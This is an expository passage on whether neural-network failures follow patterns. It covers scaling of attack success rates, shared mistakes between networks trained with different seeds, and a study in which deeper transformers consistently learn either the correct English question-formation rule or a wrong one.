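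This objection seems right about any single average, and scaling laws for the loss don't protect a model against attacks. But failures could still follow regularities of their own. For example, researchers could measure how often a particular kind of attack succeeds and how that rate changes with the model's size. A law fitted to those measurements would have the same weakness as the power laws for wildfires, because a small bend in the line would make its forecast of the worst cases badly wrong.

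Developers also need to know whether a model's errors are scattered or follow a pattern, since a second model can catch scattered errors more easily. In Jordan's two-class image tasks, networks that differed only in their random seeds disagreed about as often as each was wrong. If each is wrong on a share e of the images and both are wrong on a share b, they disagree on 2(e − b). Setting this equal to e gives b = e/2, so each network shares about half of its mistakes with the other. If their mistakes were independent, two networks with an error rate of 5 per cent would share only 5 per cent of their mistakes.

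The 2026 version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues includes a sharper test of whether errors follow a pattern. They trained small transformers on artificial English, which included turning statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?" A network could learn to move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct in English, or the first one. Every question in the training data fitted both rules, although other sentences favoured one or the other. The test used sentences where the rules give different results, such as "My unicorn who can sing does move". A network that always follows the correct rule scores 100 per cent, and one that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0.

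The team trained 80 networks of each kind, with 90 per cent of the other sentences favouring the correct rule. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70 per cent, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0. The larger networks were therefore more consistent, even when they were wrong. Scores on the training questions could not have distinguished the two groups, because both rules give the same answers there. The researchers could tell them apart only because they already knew which wrong rule to test for.
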